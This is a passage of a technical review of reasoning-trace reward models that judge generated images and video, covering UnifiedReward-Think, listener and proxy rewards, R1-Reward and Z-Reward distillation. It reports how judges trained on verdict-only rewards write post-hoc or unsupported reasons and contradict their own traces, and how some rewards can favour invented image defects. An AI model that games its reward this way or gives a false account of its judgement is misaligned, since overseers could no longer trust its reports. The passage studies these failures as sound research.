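| Benchmark | UnifiedReward | UnifiedReward-Think, verdict only | UnifiedReward-Think, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, images | 70.9 | 71.9 | 72.5 |
| GenAI-Bench, video | 77.2 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| VideoGen-Reward | 79.3 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
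| VLRewardBench, overall | 67.5 | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| VLRewardBench, hallucination | 58.1 | 70.5 | 72.7 |

Most of the improvement remains when the judge gives its verdict without writing reasons. On GenAI-Bench video, 4.4 of the 5.1 points come from training and only 0.7 from writing reasons when judging. The split is closer on generated images, at 1.0 and 0.6 points, and equal on VideoGen-Reward. Writing reasons helps a little on every benchmark, which suggests a small real benefit, although some of the differences could be noise, since VLRewardBench has only 1,250 examples and a standard error of more than a point. The benefit is largest for hallucinations, where checking an answer claim by claim should help most.

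However, when GenAI-Bench and VideoGen-Reward include tied pairs, the verdict-only judge does slightly worse than UnifiedReward, by 0.7 points on images and up to 2.9 on video. This is unsurprising, since its training data contained no ties.

Wang and colleagues call the improvement in direct verdicts "implicit reasoning" and take it as a sign that the judge has internalized what it learned to write. That is possible, but writing traces about object counts, lighting and motion may only have taught the model which features of an image to attend to. In either case, the judge no longer needs a trace to reach most of its accuracy.

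Other multimodal judges also gain little from writing reasons once they are strong. *Omni-Reward* (2025) found that reasoning before the verdict helped weaker judges but gave stronger ones little or no improvement. *Multi-Crit* (2025) found larger benefits for small models than for models of around 30 billion parameters. These comparisons concern reasoning at the time of judging and don't show what the judges gained from training with reasoning.

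The trace can change many verdicts even when the two modes have similar accuracy. On GenAI-Bench images, the modes are wrong on 28.1 and 27.5 percent of pairs. They could disagree on as few as 0.6 percent of pairs if their errors overlap as much as possible, or on as many as 55.6 percent if their errors never coincide. In the latter case, the trace would correct about as many verdicts as it makes wrong. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the modes agree, and that figure would be only a first step toward measuring how much the verdict relies on the trace.

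### The argument from added scores

Wang and colleagues recognize that a model can write plausible reasons and then take its answer from a shortcut. They argue that UnifiedReward-Think avoids this because, in its reasoning trace, it scores each image on several dimensions, adds up the scores and picks the image with the higher total. In their view, a correct verdict should therefore come from a coherent chain of steps, so checking the verdict implicitly checks the reasoning.

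Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, describe a VLM that derives −11 in its reasoning and then gives 10 as its final answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM on visual questions with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 49.0 to 53.6 percent, but the share of questions with a correct answer that the reasoning also supported barely moved, from 47.3 to 47.4 percent. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from correct answers that the reasoning didn't support. Writing out two totals before the verdict gives a judge's trace sufficiency. It also makes the judge less likely to give a verdict that contradicts its reasoning, and makes any such contradiction easy for a reader to spot.

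They do much less for the other properties. A trace of this kind goes from the image to remarks, from the remarks to scores, from the scores to totals, and from the totals to a verdict. The addition ties the verdict to the scores, but not the scores to the remarks or the remarks to the image. If the judge deducts two points for a blue cup that isn't in the image, the arithmetic is still correct. The judge could also pick a winner first and then choose scores that add up to that result. It is nearly as accurate without any scores, which shows that it has another way to reach its verdicts.

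Even the link between scores and verdict is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest when they write that the structure "enforces" alignment. The judge is prompted for totals and learned from examples to produce them, but the GRPO reward depends only on the tags and the final verdict. An answer that adds the scores incorrectly, or picks the image with the lower total, still gets the full reward if the verdict is right.

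One of their sample traces shows how loosely the scores can relate to the text. The prompt is for an image of a boy eating ramen in a restaurant. The judge gives the first image 9, 8 and 9 for semantic consistency, aesthetics and authenticity, and the second 8, 7 and 7, so the first wins by 26 to 22. But the judge makes the same complaint about the second image under all three headings, that it focuses on the boy's face. It also calls that image realistic before marking it down for authenticity. A judge that had already decided against the second image would write much the same thing, although the trace alone isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

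Adding up the scores may itself encourage such traces. Suppose people reject an image solely because it has four cups instead of three. A judge that scores faithfully might give it 6 for semantic consistency and 9 each for aesthetics and authenticity, for a total of 24. If a plainer image with three cups gets 9, 7 and 7, its total is 23 and the wrong image wins. To earn the accuracy reward, the judge would have to put far more weight on the miscount or also mark the four-cup image down for aesthetics, which would give a false account of what was wrong with it. Wang and colleagues' template lets the judge add dimensions, but it sums their scores in the same way.

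### What happens to the reasons under a verdict-only reward

Wang and colleagues did not track how the content of UnifiedReward-Think's traces changed during GRPO. Researchers who tracked this in judges of text found that the reasons often got worse as the verdicts improved.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter text judge with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, but again rewarded it only for correct verdicts, regardless of its reasons. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations, accuracy rose from 74.1 to 75.5 percent. But among the correct verdicts, the share whose reasons missed the decisive point rose from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. The share of all pairs on which the judge gave both a correct verdict and the right reasons therefore fell from 44.5 to 40.1 percent. This did not happen with an 8-billion-parameter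 judge, whose accuracy on HelpSteer3 stayed the same and whose share of wrong reasons fell slightly. Gemini 3 Pro graded the reasons against reference explanations that it had compiled from human reviews.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by a different team, looks more closely at how the reasons change. After GRPO with a verdict-only reward, the text judge that Wang and colleagues trained recovered 21 percent of the points in human explanations, down from 25 percent. On creative writing the figure fell from 24 to 17 percent. Before training, the judge mostly cited specific evidence, but afterwards it relied more on vague statements, such as that one response was more detailed. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. The team suggests that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. Checking evidence takes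 effort, and the judge received almost as much reward without doing it.

Both studies measure what the reasons contain. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the answer depends on them. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter text model on 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding only correct answers, and measured how much its answer changed when they cut the reasoning short. The answer's dependence on the reasoning fell during training on 19 of the tasks. On 18, it was close to zero by the end, so the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason. Where the final reasoning neither influenced the answer nor was sufficient to determine it, a model trained to answer directly did about as well.

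Two of their results lead to opposite expectations for UnifiedReward-Think. A small amount of supervised training on good traces before reinforcement learning raised both reliance and sufficiency, and UnifiedReward-Think has such a stage. However, without that stage, reliance rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and GRPO improved UnifiedReward-Think by at most 8 points on any benchmark in the table. The comparison is loose because solving a puzzle often requires working out intermediate results, while a VLM may be able to see at once which of two pictures is better.

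Several developers of image and video judges have since rejected the idea that checking the verdict is enough. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *VR-Thinker* that GRPO works as intended only if a correct result indicates good reasoning. A video judge that can answer only "first", "second" or "tie" will often be right by luck, so they also reward it for matching human verdicts on each dimension. With three dimensions and the overall verdict, there are 81 possible combinations, so a guess rarely gets everything right. This makes it harder for the judge to earn the full reward from a vague overall impression, but the reward still doesn't check the sentences between the verdicts.

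Other methods assess the reasoning text itself. *MagicMirror* (2025), which trains a judge to find defects in generated images, uses a language model to check whether the trace is consistent with the final labels. Gambashidze and colleagues' listener reward likewise depends on how a second model responds to the trace. UnifiedReward-Flex, the successor to UnifiedReward-Think, is trained on comparisons between traces that both reach the correct verdict. Its developers report that this improves accuracy further, which suggests that a correct verdict is not enough to validate a trace.

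## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the verdict

Reinforcement learning produces far more reasoning traces than people could read, so most developers who reward traces use a second model to grade them. Some have the grader read the trace and pick an output, some have it check whether the trace agrees with the verdict, and others have it choose the better of two traces.

### A listener that reads the trace

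The listener method of Gambashidze and colleagues adds one step to GRPO. The judge writes a trace and a verdict for a pair of images as usual. A second VLM, the listener, then receives the prompt, both images and the trace without its final answer token. The probability $p$ that the listener gives to the image people preferred becomes part of the judge's reward. The listener is not updated during training. The filter that Wang and colleagues used in PARROT also checks whether a trace leads to the right image, but the prompt printed in the paper includes no images.

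The full reward is

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.5\,\max(0,\;p-0.5)$$

The format and accuracy terms are each 1 or 0. The listener term is 0 if the listener leans towards the wrong image, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the listener is certain of the right one. For the pair with the red cups, where people chose A, four well-formed answers might earn these rewards:

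| Trace | Verdict | Listener's $p$ for A | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues clearly for A | A | 0.8 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 1.65 |
| Leans slightly towards B | A | 0.4 | 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.50 |
| Argues clearly for A | B | 0.8 | 1 + 0 + 0.15 = 1.15 |
| Argues clearly for B | B | 0.2 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |

The third answer contradicts itself, yet it gets a higher reward than the fourth, which is wrong but coherent. This happens because the listener never receives the verdict. Its probability reflects whether the trace points to the right image, and a judge can write a trace that does and still choose the wrong image. The verdict still affects the reward more than the trace does, since any right verdict is rewarded with at least 1.5 and any wrong one with at most 1.25.

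Gambashidze and colleagues use groups of ten answers. Suppose six are right and convincing (the first row of the table), two are right but unconvincing (the second row), and two are wrong (the third row). With a reward for accuracy alone, each right answer would get an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −2. With the listener term, the convincing right answers get +0.67, the unconvincing right answers −0.10, and the wrong ones −1.91. The judge therefore no longer gets credit for a right verdict that its trace doesn't support.

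The listener matters most when all ten verdicts are the same, because any difference in advantage then comes from the listener. Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies even a small difference. If all ten verdicts are right, five traces with $p = 0.8$ get an advantage of +1 and five with $p = 0.6$ get −1. If all ten are wrong, the traces that support A get the positive advantages. The advantage applies to the verdict too, so the judge also becomes more likely to end such a trace with the wrong verdict, B.

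### Accuracy and contradictions with the listener

Gambashidze and colleagues trained their judges from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, on a random 16 percent of a dataset of about 800,000 pairs. On ImageReward's test set, the listener raised accuracy from 67.2 to 67.4 percent, a gain too small to mean much. Supervised fine-tuning reached 66.9 percent.

The gains were larger on images from newer generators such as Flux, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney v6. The training images came from early versions of Stable Diffusion, so this tests generalization. Gambashidze and colleagues report improvements of up to 6 points over the judge trained without a listener. On the 5,139 pairs where people agreed most, accuracy rose from 72 to 76 percent, with a margin of 1.2 points on each figure. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, although the margin doesn't cover variation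 between training runs.

They argue that a good reason should also convince a model that did not write it. A judge trained on old images can pick up cues that predict preferences only in that dataset, and a listener without that training should be less likely to find them convincing. The results on newer images fit this account. The judge trained with the listener also outperformed one trained with a graded reward but no listener, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from a finer-grained reward. On ImageReward pairs, the judge was less accurate the more its scores differed from the listener's, but this is weaker evidence because two images of nearly equal quality would produce both disagreement and error, even with nothing wrong in the trace.

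The listener also reduced contradictions between trace and verdict on the same 5,139 pairs, from 10.1 to 8.3 percent. The text model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identified the contradictions. Gambashidze and colleagues describe the reduction as marginal, and more than four-fifths of the contradictions remained. This may be partly because the reward formula doesn't directly penalize contradiction. Neither figure measures how much the verdict relies on the trace, and their test with the reasoning removed is more informative about that.

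### Checking the trace against the verdict

A more direct remedy is to show the grader both the reasoning and the verdict. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, do this for a judge that compares text answers to questions about images. When they rewarded only the verdict, the judge often concluded in its reasoning that response 2 was better and then answered "1". They thought a judge trained this way could eventually treat the reasoning as irrelevant and fill it with repetition or noise.

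They therefore have Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct check whether the trace and the verdict agree, and use the reward

$$r = r_{\text{result}}\,(1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,r_{\text{format}}$$

A well-formed answer earns 2.0 if it is right and consistent with its trace, 1.5 if it is right but contradicts its trace, and 0.5 if it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues multiply the terms because a separate bonus for consistency would reward a judge for arguing coherently towards the wrong answer. Multiplying them also means that a self-contradictory wrong answer never earns more than a coherent one, which can happen with the listener.

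This reward promotes sufficiency but does little to promote the other properties, because a judge can pass the check by picking a winner immediately, writing anything that favours it and ending with "so response 1 is better". A trace that describes a blue cup that isn't in the image would also pass.

R1-Reward first learned from GPT-4o's traces for 200,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning then used the harder pairs, on which GPT-4o needed at least two attempts or failed three times. This stage raised accuracy on VLRewardBench from 64.8 to 71.9 percent, and on its hallucination subset from 72.3 to 85.7 percent.

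It is unclear how much of this came from the consistency reward. Zhang and colleagues write that removing it led to significant hallucination and unstable evaluations, but they give no accuracy figure for that version. Their ablation table covers only two changes that stabilize training. The first discards any advantage more than three standard deviations from the average. For example, in a batch with 255 right answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer would otherwise get an advantage of −15.96. The second limits extreme probability ratios. Accuracy on VLRewardBench fell to 69.0 percent without the first change and to 67.4 percent without the second.

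### Rewarding the criteria instead of the argument

Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, reward an earlier part of the trace. Their judge, Proxy-GRM, also compares text answers about images. It first writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the case at hand, then assesses both answers on each criterion and names a winner. A second, frozen model, the proxy, receives the question, the image, both answers and the rubric, but not the judge's assessment or verdict. The proxy writes its own assessment and picks an answer.

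The accuracy reward is +1 if the judge is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the proxy reward works the same way for the proxy's choice. With a correct format, which adds 0.5, the total is 2.5 if both models are right, −1.5 if both are wrong, and 0.5 if only one is right. A useful rubric followed by a wrong verdict gets the same reward as a misleading rubric followed by a right verdict, so the trace has far more weight here than in the listener's reward.

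A rubric also contains fewer claims that could be false. Given the criterion "the number of objects must match the prompt", the proxy still has to count the cups itself. However, the judge writes the rubric after reading both answers, so it could hint at the winner by including a criterion that only one answer satisfies. The rubrics that Qiu and colleagues print use general criteria, such as descriptive precision and avoiding fabrication, so blatant hints may be rare, but they report no test for such hints. The proxy reward also doesn't cover the judge's own assessment, which may ignore the rubric or misdescribe the image.

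The table shows accuracy in percent with and without the proxy reward.

| Training | VLRewardBench | Multimodal Reward Bench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 85.2 | 79.4 |
| GRPO without the proxy reward | 72.2 | 85.3 | 80.6 or 82.9 |
| GRPO with the proxy reward | 75.2 | 85.6 | 82.9 |

The paper gives two different figures for MM-RLHF-Reward Bench without the proxy, so the proxy added either 2.3 points or nothing. Each pair on that benchmark counts for about 0.6 points, so even the larger gain would be only four pairs. The clearest improvement is on VLRewardBench, where the judge got 38 more of the 1,247 pairs right.

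On VLRewardBench, the proxy reward helped Proxy-GRM most on general questions, where it raised accuracy from 61.8 to 68.5 percent. On the hallucination subset, it raised accuracy only from 92.4 to 93.1 percent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the proxy makes rubrics especially sensitive to factual grounding, because R1-Reward scores only 85.7 percent on that subset, but Proxy-GRM had most of its lead over R1-Reward without the proxy reward.

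They also gave the finished rubrics to other models and measured how well those models then judged. These are the results on VLRewardBench, in percent:

| Model applying the rubric | Its own rubrics | Rubrics from Proxy-GRM without the proxy reward | Rubrics from Proxy-GRM with the proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 36.9 | 52.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 43.3 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 67.8 | 69.9 |

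Proxy-GRM's rubrics clearly help other models, but most of that benefit is present even without the proxy reward. The proxy reward improved the accuracy of the models applying the rubrics by 0.4 to 4.3 points in all nine comparisons across the three benchmarks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, a rubric that hinted at the winner would raise accuracy as easily as one with better criteria.

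The choice of proxy also affected the results. A proxy that learned to apply rubrics through supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples led to a score of 75.2 percent on VLRewardBench. When Qiu and colleagues trained the same proxy further with a reward for correct verdicts, the score fell to 73.4 percent. UnifiedReward was also a better proxy than UnifiedReward-Think, with 75.0 percent compared with 73.1. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to verdict-only rewards, which can teach a model to give correct verdicts after flawed or inconsistent evaluations. If a proxy can reach the correct verdict without following the rubric, it will also approve bad rubrics. Both differences are under two points, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

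Qiu and colleagues also tried giving extra credit for a good rubric only when the judge's verdict was right, much as R1-Reward does for consistency. This did worse than adding the rubric and verdict rewards together. Both teams may still be right, because a good rubric is good even if the judge misapplies it, whereas consistency with a wrong verdict has little value.

### When the grader shares the judge's errors

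These methods all reward text that leads another model to the desired response, but that model may make the same mistakes as the judge. In R1-Reward and the main version of Proxy-GRM, the judge and the grader both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. The listener and its judge probably share a starting model too, because Gambashidze and colleagues call the listener "the instruct model" and give it the same symbol as GRPO's reference model, which is normally the judge before training. The listener is independent in that it hasn't learned the judge's habits. But if the original model tends to mistake shadows for cups, the listener and the judge may both count four cups where there are three.

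A different model would help only partly, because the listener reads the trace before it answers. If two judges are each right on 70 percent of pairs and their errors are independent, they are right about 84 percent of the time when they agree. If the second judge instead adopts whatever the first one writes, they always agree and are right only 70 percent of the time. The listener falls between these two cases, perhaps nearer the second. The Qwen model scored only 55.4 percent on ImageReward before training, so its own judgment is a weak check on a confident trace.

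Other research on VLMs supports this concern. *Words or Vision* (2025) reports that VLMs tend to follow relevant text even when it conflicts with the image, and that open models do so more than proprietary ones. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) adds that a model can follow the text even while giving more weight to visual evidence, which can happen when the text is the stronger evidence.

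*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) compares VLMs with an ideal observer that adds the evidence from the image and the text on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds. Suppose the listener, from its own view of image B, puts the odds at 3 to 1 that all the cups are red. The trace falsely states that one is blue, and the listener treats such statements as 9 to 1 evidence. The combined odds are then 3 to 1 that there is a blue cup. Even an ideal observer would accept the false claim if it had reason to trust the text that much and could not see the image well.

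An invented defect in the rejected image helps the trace, as it does with PARROT's filter. Here it raises $p$, so training with the listener can encourage such claims. Gambashidze and colleagues did not measure whether the listener made traces more accurate about the images, but they suggest adding hallucination detection in future.

*EMO-R3* (2026), a study of how VLMs reason about emotions in images, has a reward closer to that idea. The model receives the first step of its reasoning along with the image and judges whether the text can describe the image. This addresses grounding directly, but the model is checking its own description, so it may well approve an error that comes from misperceiving the image.

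Combining several graders, a seemingly obvious way to reduce shared errors, worked badly for Proxy-GRM. The best combination reached 62.7 percent on VLRewardBench, compared with 75.2 for the best single proxy and 69.5 before reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues blame conflicting signals from the proxies. That doesn't fully explain why the judge became worse than it was before reinforcement learning, since it was still rewarded for correct verdicts. The result is evidence against averaging these proxies, but it's too early to rule out combined graders in general.

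*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* describes UnifiedReward-Flex, a judge of generated images and videos. Its developers sampled two reasoning traces for each pair of outputs and trained the judge with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred trace more likely relative to the other. If only one trace reached the right verdict, they preferred that one. If both did, GPT-5.2, a stronger grader, chose the one with better reasoning, and people then checked its choices.

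| Training of UnifiedReward-Flex | GenAI-Bench, images | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | GenAI-Bench, video | MJ-Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.5 | 67.5 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| Plus pairs with one right verdict | 72.0 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
| Plus pairs with two right verdicts | 73.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 72.0 |

On three of the four benchmarks, comparing two correct traces improved accuracy more than comparing a correct trace with an incorrect one. This is some of the best evidence that rewarding the reasoning can improve verdicts on generated images and video. A control that picked between the two correct traces at random would separate the effect of GPT-5.2's choices from that of the additional training. GPT-5.2 also wrote the traces for the supervised stage, so it may have chosen traces because they resembled its own writing.

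Reasons given by people provide a standard for scoring a judge's reasoning that does not depend on how convincing a model rates it. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the study of text judges, Wang and colleagues used a language model only to match the judge's list of reasons to those people had given. The reward, average precision, is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. If people gave two reasons and the judge's first and third items match them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If the second and third items match, it is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. Wang and colleagues multiplied this score by the accuracy reward, so a wrong verdict received no reward.

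With this reward, the judge recovered 37 percent of the points made in human explanations, up from 25 percent, whereas training on verdicts alone had lowered the share. It also beat the verdict-only judge by 3 and 7 points on two benchmarks of text judgments. A judge that invented a blue cup would get no reward for it, because no person would have mentioned the cup. But people would have to write down their reasons before the method could be applied to most datasets of generated images.

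## Keeping or dropping the written reasoning at deployment

Training a generator requires only the judge's score, so a developer can train a judge to reason and then have it skip the written reasoning at deployment. UnifiedReward-Think kept most of its accuracy this way. *RefReward-SR* (Song, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller loss for a judge of super-resolution, the task of turning a low-resolution image into a sharp one. The judge is an 8-billion-parameter VLM trained with GRPO to write reasons and then a score. When it was given an empty reasoning section, so that it scored at once, its agreement with human rankings fell from 85.0 to 84.9 percent on images like those in its training data and from 80.2 to 79.8 percent on others.

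### What a written trace costs

Judges take longer to answer when they write out their reasoning. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai et al., 2026) reports that its 9-billion-parameter reasoning judges write about 750 tokens per answer, while a judge that only gives a score writes one token. The judges rate each image on four dimensions: prompt adherence, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. If each rating needs its own reasoning trace, a million images take about 3 billion tokens instead of 4 million. The difference in time is smaller than that ratio suggests, because the judge has to process the prompt and the image either way.

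A trace also interferes with one method of training generators. Some developers compute the gradient of the score, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score, and pass it back through the generator's denoising steps. This requires the score to change smoothly with the image, but the words in a trace change abruptly. For example, a slight change to the edge of a cup either leaves the trace's count of cups at "three" or changes it to "four".

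A developer can get around this by treating the finished trace as fixed and following the gradient of the score that comes after it. This may be why Jin and colleagues list their reasoning teacher as compatible with gradient training. But this gradient misses the image's effect on the score through the trace, and it misses more when the judge relies more on its reasoning. Methods such as GRPO need only the value of the score, so for them a trace mainly adds time.

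### Scores as probabilities

Z-Reward avoids both drawbacks by using two models. A teacher with 27 billion parameters writes a trace and then assigns a probability to each possible score. A student with 9 billion parameters learns to predict those probabilities from the prompt and image alone. Both are versions of the open VLM Qwen3.5.

The score that Z-Reward reports is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

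$$\mu = \sum_s s\,q(s)$$

Here $q(s)$ is the probability of score $s$. Suppose the judge rates two images of three red cups and gives these probabilities:

| Image | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

A judge that wrote down its most likely score would call this a tie. The expected score puts the first image ahead, and it changes smoothly with the probabilities, which gradient training requires. Jin and colleagues found that computing reinforcement learning rewards from expected scores instead of written ones also produced more accurate judges.

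The same holds for judges of text. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average of the judgment distribution beat the most likely judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons. Writing reasons first narrowed the distribution. When GPT-4o scored single responses on the benchmark RewardBench, the standard deviation of its scores was about 10 percent of the scale without reasons and 4 percent with them. Judges that gave scores did better without reasons in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the average. Reasons usually helped when the judge chose the better of two responses. The researchers suggest that a judge that writes out one line of reasoning commits to it and loses its initial uncertainty. Unlike Jin and colleagues, they did not train these judges to reason about scores.

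### Training the teacher

The annotators for Z-Reward scored images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. They had 15 to 20 example images to compare against for every whole score on every dimension. They also compared images made from the same prompt and moved scores by half a point where they saw a difference. The examples would take up more than 300,000 tokens, too many for the judge's prompt, so the teacher has to learn the scale from the scores.

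Jin and colleagues call their training method Group-wise Direct Score Optimization (GDSO). It adds two supervised losses to GRPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDSO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} + \alpha_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}}$$

The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the strength of the supervised losses. For the GRPO part, the teacher writes several traces for each of two images made from the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward based on how close its expected score is to the human score. Suppose people gave image A 4.5 and image B 3. An answer that gives A an expected score of 4.1 is off by 0.4 on a scale four points wide, so its reward is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. A second reward compares the gap between the two images' scores with the gap in the human scores. If the teacher's answers for B all have an expected score of 3.3, the gap is 0.8 instead of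 1.5, so the second reward is 1 − 0.7/4 = 0.825. The total reward is a weighted sum of the two.

The first supervised loss is $-\log q(\hat{s})$, where $\hat{s}$ is the score people gave. It falls as the teacher gives that score more probability. The second is the average error in the gap. Jin and colleagues chose it over the Bradley-Terry formula, which keeps rewarding a wider gap even when people saw only a small difference.

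GRPO discourages a miscount that leads to bad scores, whereas the supervised losses treat the sampled trace as fixed and adjust the score that follows it. Suppose the teacher writes that an image of three cups shows four, and people gave the image a 5. The first supervised loss makes a 5 more likely after that trace, and the teacher can reduce the loss by learning to ignore its own miscount.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised losses may occasionally make the score depend more on direct supervision than on the trace. They call these cases a minority but give no rate, and they suggest adding consistency checks between reasoning and score. Such checks, like the one in R1-Reward, would miss a trace that agrees with the score but did not influence it.

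### Training the student

The student never sees the teacher's reasons. Its loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_s q_T(s)\,\log\frac{q_T(s)}{q_S(s)}$$

where $q_T$ is the teacher's distribution after it has reasoned and $q_S$ is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives the scores 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the student gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The loss is 0.22, and it reaches zero only when the student matches all three. If the student trained only on the teacher's most likely score, 4, it would have no reason to prefer one of these distributions to the other, because both give that score a probability of 0.6.

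The teacher's probabilities for each score depend on the trace it writes. If half of its traces for a portrait mention a sixth finger and lead to a score of 2, while the other half miss the finger and lead to a 4, then over many such images the student minimizes its loss by giving each score a probability of one half. Its expected score is 3, which none of the teacher's traces would support. This averaging may improve accuracy because the score no longer depends on the luck of a single trace. However, a trace that faithfully explains the teacher's score can still explain the student's score poorly.

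### Learning the scores or learning the prose

On-policy distillation transfers the reasoning itself. The student writes a reasoning trace and a score, and the teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token given the same preceding text. The student's update favours tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student did. If the student gave the word "four" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, its advantage is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, so the update discourages that word. Because the student trains on its own text, it learns to continue from the kind of text it will produce in use, including text that contains its own mistakes.

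Jin and colleagues compared the two approaches on an internal test set with several human ratings per image. Their baselines include plain SFT, which trains the VLM to output the annotated score without reasons, and a version of the earlier reward model RewardDance. They report preference accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Size | Reasons before scoring | Preference accuracy | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
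|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Reward teacher (GDSO) | 27B | Yes | 89.6 | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| GRPO | 27B | Yes | 86.0 | 0.720 | 0.683 |
| RewardDance version | 27B | No | 84.3 | 0.667 | 0.621 |
| SFT | 27B | No | 81.4 | 0.646 | 0.591 |
| Z-Reward student | 9B | No | 88.6 | 0.739 | 0.688 |
| GDSO | 9B | Yes | 84.0 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| On-policy distillation | 9B | Yes | 83.1 | not given | not given |
| RewardDance version | 9B | No | 78.2 | 0.518 | 0.434 |
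| GRPO | 9B | Yes | 77.0 | 0.534 | 0.507 |
| SFT | 9B | No | 74.6 | 0.530 | 0.494 |

The student comes within a point of its teacher's accuracy while writing a single token. The student trained by on-policy distillation writes about 750 tokens and is 5.5 points less accurate. Jin and colleagues say this is because a small model's reasoning isn't good enough for the teacher's corrections to help much.

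The two losses also weight the score very differently. On-policy distillation averages over every token in the answer, so the score gets about 1/750 of the weight, whereas the Z-Reward student trains only on the score. The comparison is good evidence that a developer who wants accurate scores should train on scores, but it doesn't show that writing reasons makes a 9-billion-parameter judge worse. Testing that would require training a student that reasons before scoring and learns the teacher's score probabilities.

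### Reasons added after the fact

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also trains a judge on reasons that it does not write in use. It asks a VLM whether one image is better than another and takes the probability of the word "yes" as the reward. The VLM was trained on a larger model's explanations in two formats, one with the answer first and one with the reasons first. Generator training uses the answer-first format for efficiency, so the reward cannot depend on the reasons. Training on the explanations still seems to have helped. Human evaluators gave a generator trained with this judge 83.6 for prompt adherence, compared with 81.6 for one whose judge had not trained on explanations.

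Jin and colleagues' version used reasons that another large model wrote after the fact. At 27 billion parameters, it beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on every measure. At 9 billion, preference accuracy rose from 74.6 to 78.2 percent, but the Pearson correlation with human scores fell from 0.530 to 0.518 and the rank correlation fell from 0.494 to 0.434.

A judge can improve on preference accuracy and get worse on Pearson correlation because preference accuracy only compares images made from the same prompt. Suppose people score two images of cups 4.5 and 4, and two images of a castle 2.5 and 2. A judge that scores the cups 3 and 2.5 and the castles 4.5 and 4 ranks both pairs correctly but wrongly puts the castles above the cups. Jin and colleagues conclude that reasons added after the fact help a small model pick the better of two images without teaching it the rating scale. The results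 fit this conclusion, although the small drop in Pearson correlation could be noise.

### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

The Z-Reward student beats plain SFT at the same size by 14 points. Jin and colleagues describe the student as having internalized the teacher's reasoning, but their results leave other explanations open. The student learned from a model three times its size, it was trained on full probabilities whereas SFT used single scores, and its teacher had also trained with GDSO's supervised losses. Any of these could help a student even if its teacher produced no written reasoning.

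The comparison lacks a student distilled from an equally large teacher that doesn't reason. The best 27-billion-parameter judge without reasoning in the table reaches 84.3 percent. If a student could match that judge but not exceed it, reasoning might account for about the last four points. But that judge was not trained with GDSO's losses, which appear to help a lot, since GDSO beats GRPO by 3.5 points at 27 billion parameters and by 6.9 at 9 billion. A model that scores without reasoning could train on the same losses, but Jin and colleagues report no such teacher and no student distilled from one, so the share of the gain due to reasoning is unknown.

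Better controls exist for image editing. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM on 200,000 examples, jointly teaching it to rank edited images as people did and to reproduce critiques written by GPT-5. When deployed, the model outputs only a score. They then changed the text while keeping the images and human labels the same. The table shows accuracy in percent.

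| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | 67.1 |
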